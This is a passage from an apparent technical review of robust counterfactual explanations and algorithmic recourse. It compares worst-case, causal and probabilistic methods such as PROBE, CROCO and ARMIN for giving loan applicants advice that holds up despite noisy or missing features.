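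Decision trees violate this condition because their scores jump from one leaf to the next. All points in a rejecting leaf have the same score, so the adversarial problem may return a perturbation that only just crosses the boundary. Maragno and colleagues give an example with a feature that must stay at or below 0.5 and can be off by up to 1. The robust answer is −0.5, but the proposals move by a quarter, then a sixteenth, then a sixty-fourth, and never get past −0.33. To prevent this, the method replaces the constant score in each rejecting leaf with one that gets worse towards the middle of the leaf. Solving the adversarial problem then gives the deepest violation, and the predicted class stays the same except on the edges of leaves.

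The guarantee takes computing time. The experiments in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* used 20 inputs from each of three datasets, with features scaled to between 0 and 1 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. With a box of radius 0.05 on the diabetes data, a shallow decision tree took about a second and a random forest of five trees about four seconds. A forest of 100 trees ran out of time on 13 of the 20 inputs, and a boosted ensemble of 100 trees ran out of time on all 20. Almost all of the growth in computing time comes from the master problem, which becomes harder to solve with every perturbation added to the list.

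If the method runs out of time, the user still gets a proposal, along with the radius within which it is valid. For the boosted ensemble, that radius averaged 0.022 instead of the intended 0.05. A faster variant for decision trees requires the whole box to fit inside one leaf. Its running time doesn't depend on the size of the box, but it recommends larger changes than necessary, and the excess grows with the box.

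With the larger box, the method took about 2 seconds for a neural network with 100 hidden units on data with 4 features. On data with 34 features, it ran out of time on half of the inputs and averaged 290 seconds on the others. These figures do not fit well with the paper's conclusion that running time depends mainly on the complexity of the model and less on the number of features. The boxes were also small compared with the uncertainty from a missing value, which could be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, a range ten times the width of the larger box.

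Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the same trade-off across research on explanation, fairness and privacy. Exact optimisation gives global guarantees that gradient-based methods lack, but it is hard to scale. They also report that leading solvers for mixed-integer problems, the type used here, have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. The time limits in the 2023 experiments are therefore likely to become less of a constraint.

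### When features affect one another

Changing one feature can also change another, which affects how large the first change needs to be. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that grants a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But the required increase is 1 if they spend half of any extra income, and no increase is enough if they spend all of it.

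Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues build causal links between features into the uncertainty set. The set contains every individual who could result from a small change in the causal model's background terms, including the change's effects on other features. In their example, savings equal income plus a background term. A change in the background term for income moves both features in the same direction, so the set stretches towards people whose income and savings are both higher or both lower. It extends less far towards people with lower income and higher savings, because that requires opposing changes in the two background terms.

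The causal link affects both the size of the allowance and the effect of the action. Suppose the two features in the running example are income and savings, and the changes in the background terms have a Euclidean size of at most 0.5. The sum can then fall by up to 1.12, compared with 0.71 if the features were independent. But raising income also raises savings, so raising income by 1.56 is enough for everyone in the set. If the features were independent, an applicant who could change only income would have to raise it by 2.71.

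A causal set suits changes in a person's life, such as reduced working hours, but not recording errors, which leave the person's other features unchanged. A lender worried about both has to combine the causal set with an ordinary one.

The set also depends on having the right causal model, which even unlimited data may not reveal. Plečko and colleagues construct two models in which a feature *X*, either 0 or 1, affects a score *W*, and the classifier accepts if *W* is at least 1. In the first model, *W* is *X* plus a background term. In the second, *W* is *X* plus the term when *X* is 0 and *X* minus the term when *X* is 1. Because the term is symmetric around zero, the models produce identical data, even in experiments that set *X* at random. For a person with *X* = 0 and *W* = 0.5, changing *X* to 1 gives a score of 1.5 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, so the change leads to acceptance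 only in the first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that the causal model is known or that data can approximate it well. For the census data and one of the two reoffending datasets, they took the causal graph from earlier research and fitted the equations themselves. For the German credit data and the other reoffending dataset, they assumed that each feature can change independently.

### Do background factors stay fixed?

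Causal methods usually estimate what would have happened to the same person under the same background conditions if they had taken the action. Plečko and colleagues object that people take the action later, when some of those conditions have changed. Their example is a student who skips office hours and fails an exam, then attends office hours and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability is the same at both attempts, but their sleep and stress differ. The student might pass the second time even without attending office hours.

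In the numerical version, the exam score is 1 point for attending office hours, plus twice the student's ability, plus their sleep level, minus their stress level. Ability, sleep and stress are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and the pass mark is 1. A student who did not attend scored 0. If ability, sleep and stress stayed the same, attending would raise the score to exactly 1, and the student would certainly pass. If sleep and stress are drawn again, and the adviser knows only the first score, the probability of passing is one half.

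Someone who could observe the student's ability would give a different probability. For a student with an ability of 1, Plečko and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.76, but they include ability only once, although it appears twice in their formula. The formula as stated gives 0.92.

The objection applies fully to methods that hold the background terms constant and only partly to the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which lets those terms shift by up to ε. But ε may have to be much larger than the values they call reasonable. For the student who scored 0 to have a 95% chance of passing, the recommended action would have to add about 4 points, and attending office hours adds only 1. A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so no finite uncertainty set covers every possible retake. Plečko and colleagues therefore require a minimum probability of success instead.

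Calculating that probability from ordinary data requires an assumption called post-recourse stability. The stable part of each background term must stay the same, and the part that varies must follow the same distribution as before. The second requirement fails if, for example, people do better on a standardised test because they have taken it before. Even if the assumption holds, data from a single point in time cannot show how closely a person's later circumstances resemble their earlier ones, so the adviser has to try several degrees of resemblance and compare the results.

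Plečko and colleagues did this with data on 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit. They simulated the effect of a better repayment record and a lower credit-card balance on applicants whom a model had rejected. As they assumed less resemblance, the predicted outcomes for the same person spread out, and the probability of acceptance changed. Records of the same people before and after they acted would show how much resemblance to assume. The researchers provide methods for using such records but had to test them on simulated ones, so how much people's circumstances change between applications remains unmeasured.

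### When robust advice exists and who pays for it

Sometimes no single action works for every plausible feature value. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that this can be true for every applicant, even if each has an action that would work for their exact features. For example, a classifier might accept and reject in alternating stripes, each narrower than ε. Anyone can reach an accepting stripe, but an error of ε can move them out of it.

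Robust advice exists for everybody in at least two situations, both of which require linear causal relationships. In the first, people can change every feature, and the classifier accepts at least one point together with its whole neighbourhood, so everybody can aim for that point. In the second, the classifier is linear, and people can change at least one feature without limit. That feature must also have a nonzero overall effect on the score, including its effects through other features.

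Limits on feature values can make robust advice impossible even in simple cases. If neither feature in the running example can exceed 2.25, the applicant can still reach (2, 2), but the largest sum is 4.5, below the 4.71 required for a Euclidean allowance of 0.5.

Where robust advice does exist, the applicant pays for it. For a linear classifier with independent features that have no upper limit, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues bound the increase in cost relative to the original action δ:

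extra cost / original cost ≤ ε‖*w*‖\* / (*w* · δ).

The denominator is the amount by which the original action raises the score. In the running example, the bound is 0.71 / 2, or 35%, which equals the actual increase from 1.41 to 1.91. The proportional increase is largest for applicants who came closest to being accepted. An applicant whose features sum to 3.9 needs an increase of 0.1 without the allowance and 0.81 with it, about eight times as much.

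Features that the applicant cannot change make this worse, because errors in them count towards the allowance but the applicant has to make up for them by changing other features. If the classifier gave the second feature a weight of 3 and the applicant could change only the first, the allowance would rise from 0.71 to 1.58, and the applicant would have to cover all of it by changing the first feature.

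Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose shifting part of this burden to the lender by training the classifier differently. They add two penalties to the training objective. The first grows when the classifier's score near the training data departs from a straight-line approximation, because robust advice is easier to find for models that behave linearly. The second penalizes strong responses to features that people cannot change. These penalties may reduce the classifier's predictive accuracy.

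On the same five datasets, with an allowance of 0.1 standard deviations, the penalties increased the share of people for whom the search found robust advice by up to 100% compared with ordinary training. The advice generally required equal or smaller changes. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two datasets and did not fall on the other three. For neural networks, both penalties were necessary. Training only on features that people can change also made robust advice easier to find, but it often led to poor predictions. An earlier method, which makes the classifier more sensitive to changeable features, produced advice that required only small changes, but it was generally less effective at making robust advice available.

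Two choices in the experiment favour the proposal. The experiment used the penalty strength that made robust advice most available while keeping accuracy acceptable. It also counted an action as robust if the attack failed to undo it, which for a neural network does not prove that the action is robust.

### Features to change and features to keep

Virgolin and Fracaros choose the explanation with the lowest worst-case total cost, as in their comparison of treatments for a heart patient. This is less demanding than validity throughout the set, because a setback may still leave a person short of the desired outcome. Every setback invalidates the closest counterfactual point, so they don't have to search for the harmful ones and can simply add up the largest plausible setbacks, which takes time proportional to the number of features.

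Checking only the extremes doesn't work for the features that should stay the same, because a moderate error in one of them can be harmful even if the largest plausible error is not. Virgolin and Fracaros draw random perturbations of these features, 64 in their main experiments, and score the explanation by the share that the classifier still accepts. They point out that a perfect score doesn't guarantee that every possible perturbation would be accepted. If all 64 samples pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4.6% at the 95% confidence level.

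They added both measures to a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate solutions and keeps the best. The algorithm uses only the model's predictions, so it works with random forests as well as neural networks. For each of five datasets, they specified by hand how much each feature might plausibly change. For example, savings might end up 10% above or below the intended amount, and delays in the judicial system might add two years to a defendant's age.

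They then estimated how often an ordinary search finds a robust explanation by accident. They ran the search with and without the robustness measures and counted how often the two results matched, treating numerical values as equal if they differed by no more than 5% of the feature's range. In each cell, the first figure is for random forests and the second for neural networks.

| Dataset | Robust in the features to change | Robust in the features to keep | Robust in both |
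|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 42% / 27% | 44% / 26% | 27% / 6% |
| Income | 4% / 2% | 40% / 52% | 0% / 0% |
| House prices | 84% / 97% | 63% / 80% | 54% / 69% |
| Productivity | 57% / 89% | 37% / 42% | 26% / 38% |
| Recidivism | 37% / 56% | 8% / 1% | 6% / 1% |

Outside the house-price data, an ordinary search seldom finds an explanation that is robust in both respects. The figures probably understate how often it does, because two different explanations can both be robust, and a randomised search can return different answers by chance. The large differences between datasets are more informative. On the income data, ordinary explanations almost never match those that allow for setbacks, but about half match those that protect the features to keep, so testing only one kind of robustness could lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

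Virgolin and Fracaros also found that recovering from perturbations takes much less effort with robust explanations than with ordinary ones, even when the perturbations are random rather than worst-case. Robustness was easier to achieve for the features that an explanation recommends changing than for those it leaves alone. Maragno and colleagues object that the approach assumes people can make a further effort after a setback, whereas some have time for only one attempt.

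### Does worst-case protection ask too much?

An applicant whose record is accurate gains nothing from the allowance but still has to make the larger change. With many features, the allowance can also guard against combinations of errors that almost never occur. Suppose a classifier adds up 20 features, each off by up to 0.5. In the worst case, all 20 errors point in the harmful direction, which requires an allowance of 10. If the errors are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the allowance covers a total error nearly eight standard deviations from the average.

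Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that it is better to ask for enough at the start. Without the allowance, if the lender keeps its promise to people who fall short, some of them will receive loans they cannot repay, which may lead to bankruptcy and shut them out of future credit. If the lender breaks its promise, their effort was wasted and they have reason to distrust the next recommendation.

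This is a good argument for having some allowance, but it doesn't show that the allowance must cover the worst case. The harm from leniency depends on how far the applicant falls short. An applicant who ends at 3.95 is hardly a greater risk than one who ends at 4, so a lender could honour its promise to people who narrowly miss and reserve the allowance for larger errors. It could also accept a small chance that the recommendation fails, which in the example with 20 features would remove most of the extra change required of the applicant.

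Worst-case protection is easier to defend when failure has severe consequences, when people get only one attempt, or when nobody can say which errors are likely. For cases where people can try again, Virgolin and Fracaros offer a less demanding approach, in which only those who suffer a setback have to do more.

A lender can also reduce the uncertainty. For a linear classifier, the allowance is proportional to ε, so if checking payslips halves the possible error in the running example from 0.5 to 0.25, the extra increase falls from 0.71 to 0.35 for every applicant. Checking payslips does not reduce uncertainty about changes that happen after the lender gives its advice.

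## How can the chance of failure be limited instead of ruled out?

A lender that accepts a stated chance of failure can ask for a smaller change than worst-case protection requires. Pawelczyk and colleagues developed PROBE ("probabilistically robust recourse"), which lets the user choose how often the advice may fail. They designed it for people who carry out advice imprecisely, but it also covers errors in the recorded features when those errors have the same effect.

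The user sets a target *r* for the invalidation rate, written Δ(*x'*), which is the chance that random noise ε undoes a valid counterfactual point *x'*. PROBE then searches by gradient descent for the point that minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

λ₁ · max(0, Δ(*x'*) − *r*) + λ₂ · (*f*(*x'*) − *s*)² + λ₃ · *d*(*x*, *x'*).

Here *f* is the model's score, shifted so that the classifier accepts when it is above zero. The first term penalises a failure rate above the target and is otherwise zero. The second pulls the score towards a target score *s*, normally zero, and the third is the cost. Gradient descent needs a smooth expression for Δ, and counting how many noisy copies of *x'* the classifier rejects doesn't give one because the count changes in jumps.

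### A formula for the failure rate

For a linear classifier, the rate has an exact formula. The score is *f*(*x'*) = *w* · *x'* − *b*, and noise changes it by *w* · ε. If the noise on each feature is independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then *w* · ε is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖*w*‖. The classifier rejects the noisy point when *w* · ε is below −*f*(*x'*), so

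Δ(*x'*) = 1 − Φ(*f*(*x'*) / (σ‖*w*‖)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. At the boundary the score is zero and Φ(0) is one half. Half of all errors lower the score and half raise it, so the cheapest advice fails half the time however small the noise is.

In the running example, the score is the sum of the two features minus 4, and ‖*w*‖ is √2. With σ = 0.5, the noisy score has a standard deviation of 0.71. A failure rate of 10% requires a score 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.91. The nearest point with that score is about (2.45, 2.45).

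| Accepted failure rate | Surplus over the threshold | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 35% | 0.27 | 1.61 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.05 |
| 5% | 1.16 | 2.24 |
| 1% | 1.64 | 2.58 |
| 0.1% | 2.19 | 2.96 |

Each further one-percentage-point cut in the failure rate requires a larger increase in distance, and no finite distance brings the rate to zero. Lowering the rate from 50% to 49% adds 0.01 to the distance, from 10% to 9% adds 0.03, and from 2% to 1% adds 0.14.

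A non-robust method can reach the same points by aiming at a higher score, here a sum of 4.91 instead of 4. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove this for logistic regression and the method of Wachter and colleagues. For linear models, aiming at a higher score is also safer than minimising the three-part objective, whose second term pulls the point back towards the boundary. With the weights from the paper's experiments (λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1), even if cost is given no weight, the other two terms balance in the running example at a failure rate of about 26%. A 10% target would need a larger λ₁ or a higher *s*. The paper's pseudocode also contains an error. Its loop ends as soon as the classifier accepts the point *or* the rate meets the target, while the text correctly requires both.

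### Two allowances that answer different questions

The worst-case solution for an error radius of 0.5 has a surplus of 0.71, exactly one standard deviation of the noisy score, so it would fail 16% of the time under this noise. Its guarantee covers only errors up to 0.5 in size, and 61% of the errors drawn from this distribution are larger. Most of these larger errors are harmless because they raise the sum or lower it by less than the surplus.

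For a linear classifier, the two allowances differ only by a constant factor. Worst-case protection with radius ε adds ε‖*w*‖ to the threshold, and a target failure rate *r* adds Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*) · σ‖*w*‖. With σ = 0.5, a 10% failure rate gives the same advice as a worst-case radius of 0.64. But a lender needs to know how large errors can get to set a radius, and how they are distributed to set a rate.

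A lender that wants a 10% failure rate might guard against every error inside a circle that contains 90% of them. That circle has a radius of 1.07, and the resulting advice fails only 1.6% of the time, so it requires larger changes than necessary. With 20 features, the sphere has a radius of 2.67, although a margin of 0.64 would still be enough for a 10% failure rate.

### Costs and failure rates in experiments

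Pawelczyk and colleagues tested PROBE on census, reoffending and credit data, with features scaled to between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They set the target failure rate at 35% and measured each failure rate with 10,000 random draws per person. The table lists the average failure rate, then the average sum of absolute feature changes. ROAR is a min-max method that guards against changes to the model.

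| Model and data | Wachter and colleagues | PROBE | Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, census | 46%, 0.62 | 34%, 1.56 | 2%, 2.68 | 0%, 3.56 |
| Linear, reoffending | 47%, 0.22 | 28%, 0.63 | 0%, 1.74 | 0%, 2.99 |
| Linear, credit | 45%, 0.49 | 24%, 0.60 | 35%, 1.27 | 0%, 1.74 |
| Network, census | 50%, 0.30 | 35%, 1.43 | seldom valid | 0%, 19.8 |
| Network, reoffending | 46%, 0.20 | 33%, 0.80 | seldom valid | 1%, 6.41 |
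| Network, credit | 43%, 0.26 | 25%, 0.47 | seldom valid | seldom valid |

PROBE met its target on average in all six settings. The paper's introduction says that PROBE requires smaller changes to the input than the two min-max methods and is more robust, but on linear models it was more robust in only one of six comparisons. In the other five it required smaller changes and failed more often, as expected with a target that allowed failure 35% of the time. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest, probably correctly, that the min-max methods did badly on neural networks because the versions tested replace the network with a local linear approximation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got much better results on networks with their own search method.

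The changes PROBE recommended were between 1.2 and 4.8 times as large as those recommended by Wachter and colleagues, a bigger increase than the formula predicts. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, going from a 50% to a 35% failure rate requires only about 0.04 of extra straight-line distance if every feature can change. On the linear census model, PROBE added 0.94. Adding up absolute changes and having features that people cannot change both increase the figure, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The search probably stops some way from the smallest change that meets the target.

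Later reruns of PROBE match its published results on linear models but not on neural networks. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 of PROBE's published figures with its own and found 26 within 15%. The largest discrepancies were in the costs for neural networks and in the standard deviations. In the paper's main benchmark, PROBE found a valid counterfactual for every rejected person when the model was linear. On networks with two hidden layers, it did so for only 68% in the reoffending data, 50% in the credit data and 26% in the census data, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues had reported 99% to 100% on smaller networks. The deeper networks or the new implementation may explain the difference. PROBE took 11 to 13 minutes to process at most 50 people.

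### When the boundary is not straight

For other differentiable models, PROBE replaces *w* in the formula with the gradient of the score at *x'*. This treats the boundary as a straight line, so the result can be too high or too low.

Suppose a classifier accepts applicants only if both features are at least 2, and its score is the smaller feature minus 2. At (2.64, 2.65) the score is 0.64, and only the first feature affects it. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives a failure rate of 10%. But an error in either feature can cause a rejection, so the true rate is about 19%. If the classifier required only one feature to be at least 2, the formula would again give about 10%, while the true rate would be about 1%.

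This classifier is also a small decision tree, and Pawelczyk and colleagues have an exact formula for trees. Each accepting leaf is a box, so the probability of landing in it is the product of one normal probability per feature. Adding these probabilities over all accepting boxes and subtracting the sum from 1 gives the failure rate, here the correct 19%. A random forest cuts the space into too many boxes for this, so Pawelczyk and colleagues first train a single tree to imitate the forest, and the result is exact only for that tree.

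*Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) replaces the approximation with an upper bound. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's predicted probability of acceptance and τ the threshold for accepting. The soft invalidation rate Θ is the average of 1 − *p*(*x'* + ε) over the noise ε. Whenever the classifier rejects a noisy point, 1 − *p* is at least 1 − τ, so the rejection rate is at most Θ / (1 − τ). Gradient descent can use Θ because it changes smoothly, unlike a count of rejections.

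The method, called CROCO, estimates Θ from *K* random draws and adds a safety margin *m*. For a given point,

Δ(*x'*) ≤ (Θ_estimated + *m*) / (1 − τ) with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*m*²*K*).

With 500 draws, a margin of 0.1 and a threshold of one half, there is a more than 99.9% probability that the true failure rate is at most 0.2 plus twice the estimate. This holds for any noise distribution.

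Guyomard and colleagues generated 500 counterfactuals per setting for neural networks on the same three kinds of data, with target failure rates from 5% to 35%. Individual PROBE counterfactuals often had failure rates above the target, which was not visible in the averages from the earlier experiments. CROCO's failure rates were typically lower, and its bound held in every case. It also required smaller changes than PROBE, except on the reoffending data at the lowest noise level.

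The guarantee is weaker than it appears from these results. With a margin of 0.1, the bound can never fall below 20%, so the experiments could not have certified any of the targets from 5% to 20%, even for a point that never failed. Certifying 10% with equal confidence would require a margin of about 0.01, and therefore 50,000 draws instead of 500. The average predicted probability of acceptance around the point would also have to be at least 96%. A model with cautious scores might never reach that average. If it predicts a 70% probability throughout the accepted region, the bound is at least 60%, even though no noisy point inside that region is rejected.

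### Does real error look like this noise?

The experiments with PROBE use independent noise of equal size on every feature. Real errors are seldom like this. A lender may have an applicant's salary from a payslip but their spending from memory, and someone who overstates one figure may overstate others. The formula can handle errors that differ in size or vary together, because the proof by Pawelczyk and colleagues covers any covariance matrix Σ, which describes the size of each feature's error and how the errors vary together. The term σ‖*w*‖ then becomes √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*).

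In the running example, the surplus needed for a 10% failure rate falls from 0.91 to 0.64 if only the first feature is uncertain. It rises to 1.22 if both features are uncertain and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. In that case, advice computed as if the errors were independent fails 17% of the time.

Advice fails more often when errors don't average to zero. If applicants overstate the first feature by 0.5 on average, advice meant to fail 10% of the time fails 28% of the time. Adding 0.5 to the surplus restores the 10% rate, but the lender needs verified records to measure the bias.

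Recording errors can average zero across all applicants but not among those with the same record. Suppose the true values of a feature average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and recording errors have the same standard deviation. Someone recorded at 1 has a true value of 1.5 on average, because an unusually low record is more likely than others to contain a downward error. A lender that centred the noise on the record would ask this person for a larger increase than needed.

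More recent methods fit the noise to the data. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the normal distribution around the counterfactual point by an estimate of how common each combination of features is. Under this noise, PROBE's failure rate rose from 24% to 66% on German credit data and from 33% to 73% on reoffending data, but only from 35% to 37% on census data. CROCO's failure rates on the same three datasets were 16%, 12% and 54%. The paper's own method, ROSE, learns a sequence of single-feature changes by trial and error. When trained for this noise, it failed at most 22% of the time on all three datasets, but it found valid advice for only 82% of people in the German credit data, while PROBE found it for everyone.

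When the noise also grew with the size of the change, PROBE failed 47% to 70% of the time, partly because its larger changes added more noise. In the running example, a wider margin still lowers the failure rate under this kind of noise, but by less. If the variance is proportional to the distance and σ is 0.5 for the original change of 1.41, a 10% failure rate requires a distance of 2.22, compared with 2.05 when σ stays at 0.5.

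Xuan and colleagues' noise describes people who end up near the counterfactual point. Modelling measurement error requires the same product, but centred on the *recorded* features. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value given the record is proportional to how common that value is, multiplied by the probability of the error that would produce the record. That distribution would correct for the unusually low records described above, and its shifted mean and smaller spread would carry over to the outcome.

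*Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (Liao, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the worst-case approach but stretches the uncertainty set along directions in which features vary together among rejected people. If the boundary is straight and the set is an ellipsoid, the allowance is a radius γ times √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*). Setting γ = 1.28 then gives the same advice as allowing a 10% failure rate under normal noise with covariance Σ. But Σ here is the covariance of people's features, not of errors in recording them. To account for recording errors, a lender would have to estimate Σ by checking a sample of records against reliable documents.

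Some failure can also be tolerated when it is uncertain how features affect one another. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) considers data that fit several causal graphs, so an action may work under one graph and fail under another. Requiring success under every graph can rule out all advice. With a family of 20 models, the method found advice for 100 people when the action had to work under graphs carrying 60% of the total weight, for 95 people at 80%, and for 38 at 90%. The weights are a judgement about which graph is right. If the true graph is one of those under which the advice was allowed to fail, the advice could fail for many people at once, because this error, unlike random noise, doesn't vary from person to person.

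### Who should choose the rate?

Pawelczyk and colleagues want the person who receives the advice to choose the failure rate, since some people would accept extra effort for more certainty and others would not. This is reasonable when the noise comes from how people carry out the advice, which they may be able to judge for themselves. But an applicant cannot judge how accurate the lender's records are, so the lender has to supply an estimate of the noise distribution, and a 10% failure rate is only as reliable as that estimate.

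Choosing a failure rate also implies a judgment about how bad failure is compared with extra effort. In the running example, 10% is the best choice for someone who thinks failing is as bad as 2.8 units of extra effort, about twice the effort that the easiest advice requires. A rate of 35% is best for someone who thinks failing is as bad as 1.35 units. A lender could offer applicants a short list of rates and distances, like the table above, and let them pick. It is not known whether applicants would understand such a list, as none of the studies that Jiang and colleagues surveyed in 2024 tested robustness with users.

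## What can be done when a feature value is missing?

Methods that allow for noise assume that the true value is near the recorded one, so they have no starting point when the value is missing. Single imputation fills the blank with one estimate, which the search for a counterfactual then treats as exact. Kanamori and colleagues propose ARMIN (algorithmic recourse with multiple imputation), which instead looks for advice that works for most of the values the missing feature might have. As of April 2026, Leofante and colleagues knew of no other method designed for counterfactual explanations on incomplete inputs.

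### Why one estimate is not enough

Kanamori and colleagues point out that single imputation misleads the applicant whenever it flips the classifier's prediction or leads to a recommended change smaller than the smallest one that would work. These conditions don't establish how often the advice fails. If an imputation method guesses too high as often as too low, the smallest change that appears sufficient for a linear classifier fails about half the time, as it does under random noise. More accurate imputation reduces the size of the shortfalls but not how often they occur.

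Imputation can predict every decision correctly and still produce advice that fails this often. Suppose the applicant's second feature is 1 and the missing value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the lender fills in 1, it correctly predicts a rejection every time, because the true sum never exceeds 3. But the resulting advice, an increase of 2, works only if the missing value is at least 1, which is true half the time.

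An experiment on credit data produced a similar figure. In *Counterfactual Explanation with Missing Values*, the first version of the ARMIN paper, Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2023) deleted the monthly income of older borrowers whom a logistic regression had classed as likely to default. After single imputation, the advice worked for 47.3% of these borrowers.

Other kinds of explanation are also sensitive to imputation. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) deleted 40% of the values in a wine-quality dataset and filled them in with averages. The model's mean squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the measured importance of alcohol, the strongest predictor, fell drastically. In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) warn that the choice of imputation method can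 distort Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features.

Kanamori and colleagues also bound how far the advice can be from the best advice on average. They assume a linear classifier, features that can all change freely, straight-line cost, and one missing feature *m* that the lender fills in with its mean. If δ̂ is the action computed from the imputed input and δ\* is the lowest-cost action for the true input, then

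average of ‖δ̂ − δ\*‖² ≤ (*w*ₘ²σₘ² + γ*p*) / ‖*w*‖².

Here *w*ₘ is the missing feature's weight and σₘ² is its variance. *p* is the probability that imputation flips the prediction, and γ is the average squared distance of the true score from the threshold when it does. A missing value therefore matters most when the feature varies widely and has a large weight compared with the other features.

In the running example, suppose the second feature is 1 and the missing value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4. If the lender fills in 2, the bound on the average squared error is 0.71, and the actual average is 0.5. The squared size of the recommended change is also 0.5, so the typical error is as large as the recommended change.

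A more general version of the bound replaces the variance with the imputation method's mean squared error, so more accurate estimates give a better bound. By this measure, a single random draw is a poor guess. If the lender draws a value at random from the spread around a regression's estimate instead of using the estimate itself, the mean squared error doubles. Many random draws are useful, however, because their spread shows how uncertain the value is.

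### How ARMIN uses several completions

ARMIN draws *N* plausible completions of the applicant's record, *x̂*₁ to *x̂*_N, which differ only in the missing features. The method then searches for the lowest-cost action that works for at least a share ρ of the completions:

minimise cost(δ) subject to (1/*N*) · #{*n* : *h*(*x̂*ₙ + δ) = *t*} ≥ ρ.

The left side of the constraint estimates the action's expected validity. Kanamori and colleagues drew 100 completions with MICE and set ρ to 0.75 in their main experiments.

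Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) leaves the first feature blank and can change only the second. ARMIN draws 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the blank, which average 1.25.

| Method | Increase in the second feature | Completions for which it works | Works for the true value, 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the mean, 1.25 | 1.75 | 2 of 4 | No |
| ARMIN, ρ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 of 4 | No |
| ARMIN, ρ = 0.75 | 2 | 3 of 4 | Yes |
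| ARMIN, ρ = 1 | 2.5 | 4 of 4 | Yes |

Filling in the mean leads to a larger recommended increase than ARMIN gives at ρ = 0.5, but works for the same two completions. At ρ = 0.75, ARMIN's recommendation happens to be exactly right for this applicant. It would also recommend an increase of 2 to someone whose missing value was 2, although they would need an increase of only 1. People whose missing value is better than the lender expects are therefore told to make a larger change than they need because they left the field blank.

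To find the best action, ARMIN extends the integer programs that Ustun and colleagues developed. The solver chooses from a fixed list of changes for each feature. It also sets a binary variable νₙ for each completion, which can be 1 only if the action works for that completion. For a linear classifier with threshold *b*, the constraints are

ν₁ + … + ν_N ≥ ρ*N*, and *w* · (*x̂*ₙ + δ) − *b* ≥ *M*(1 − νₙ) for every *n*.

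The constant *M* is a negative number below any score that an allowed action could produce. If νₙ is 1, the right side is zero and the classifier has to accept the completion. If νₙ is 0, the constraint has no effect, so the classifier may reject that completion.

These extra variables are unnecessary for a linear classifier. Any action raises the score of every completion by the same amount, so it succeeds first for the completions that started closest to the threshold. A lender could sort the completions from highest score to lowest, find the one at which the required share is reached, and compute ordinary advice for it. With ρ = 0.75 in the example, that completion is (1, 1).

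Neural networks and random forests have no such fixed order. One action may work when the missing income is low and another when it is high, so the solver has to select which completions the recommended action will not work for. It also needs a separate copy of the model's internal variables for every completion. For a network with 30 ReLU units and 100 completions, this means 3,000 binary variables for the units alone.

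Kanamori and colleagues found that the solver often failed to find low-cost actions for the full problem in time, so in their experiments they solved smaller problems instead. They picked 10 of the 100 completions at random, solved the problem for those with a 60-second limit, and repeated this ten times. They then checked each resulting action against all 100 completions and chose the lowest-cost one that worked for at least 75. This action satisfies the original constraint, but one with a lower cost may exist.

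### How many completions are enough?

The more features are missing, the harder it is to draw a completion close to the truth. Kanamori and colleagues calculate how many draws make it likely that at least one completion is within ε of the true value in every missing feature. If each of *m* missing features has a range of width *R* and the draws are uniform, the chance of having no such completion is at most α when

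*N* ≥ ln(1/α) · (*R* / 2ε)^*m*.

For a range of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, a 95% chance of getting at least one close completion requires about 30 uniform draws for one missing feature, 300 for two and 3,000 for three. The experiments used 100 completions in all three cases. With 100 uniform draws, the chance is almost 100% for one missing feature, 63% for two and 10% for three.

The proof also assumes that the true value is at least ε from either end of its range. If it is exactly at one end, only half as many draws will be close enough, so one feature needs 60 draws instead of 30.

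But ARMIN doesn't depend on having a completion close to the truth. At ρ = 0.75 it can give up on a quarter of the completions, possibly including the closest one. It is more important that the share of completions for which an action works is close to the true expected validity. Kanamori and colleagues bound this error too. For a linear classifier, with 95% confidence, the share overstates expected validity by at most

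√(2 ln(*N* + 1) / *N*) + √(ln 20 / 2*N*).

With 100 completions, the possible error is 0.43, so an action that works for 75% of them is guaranteed, at that confidence, only an expected validity of at least 32%. This is too pessimistic. Because the completions of a linear classifier have a fixed order, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about estimating a distribution from a sample, removes the first term. This reduces the possible error to 0.12 and raises the guaranteed expected validity to 63%.

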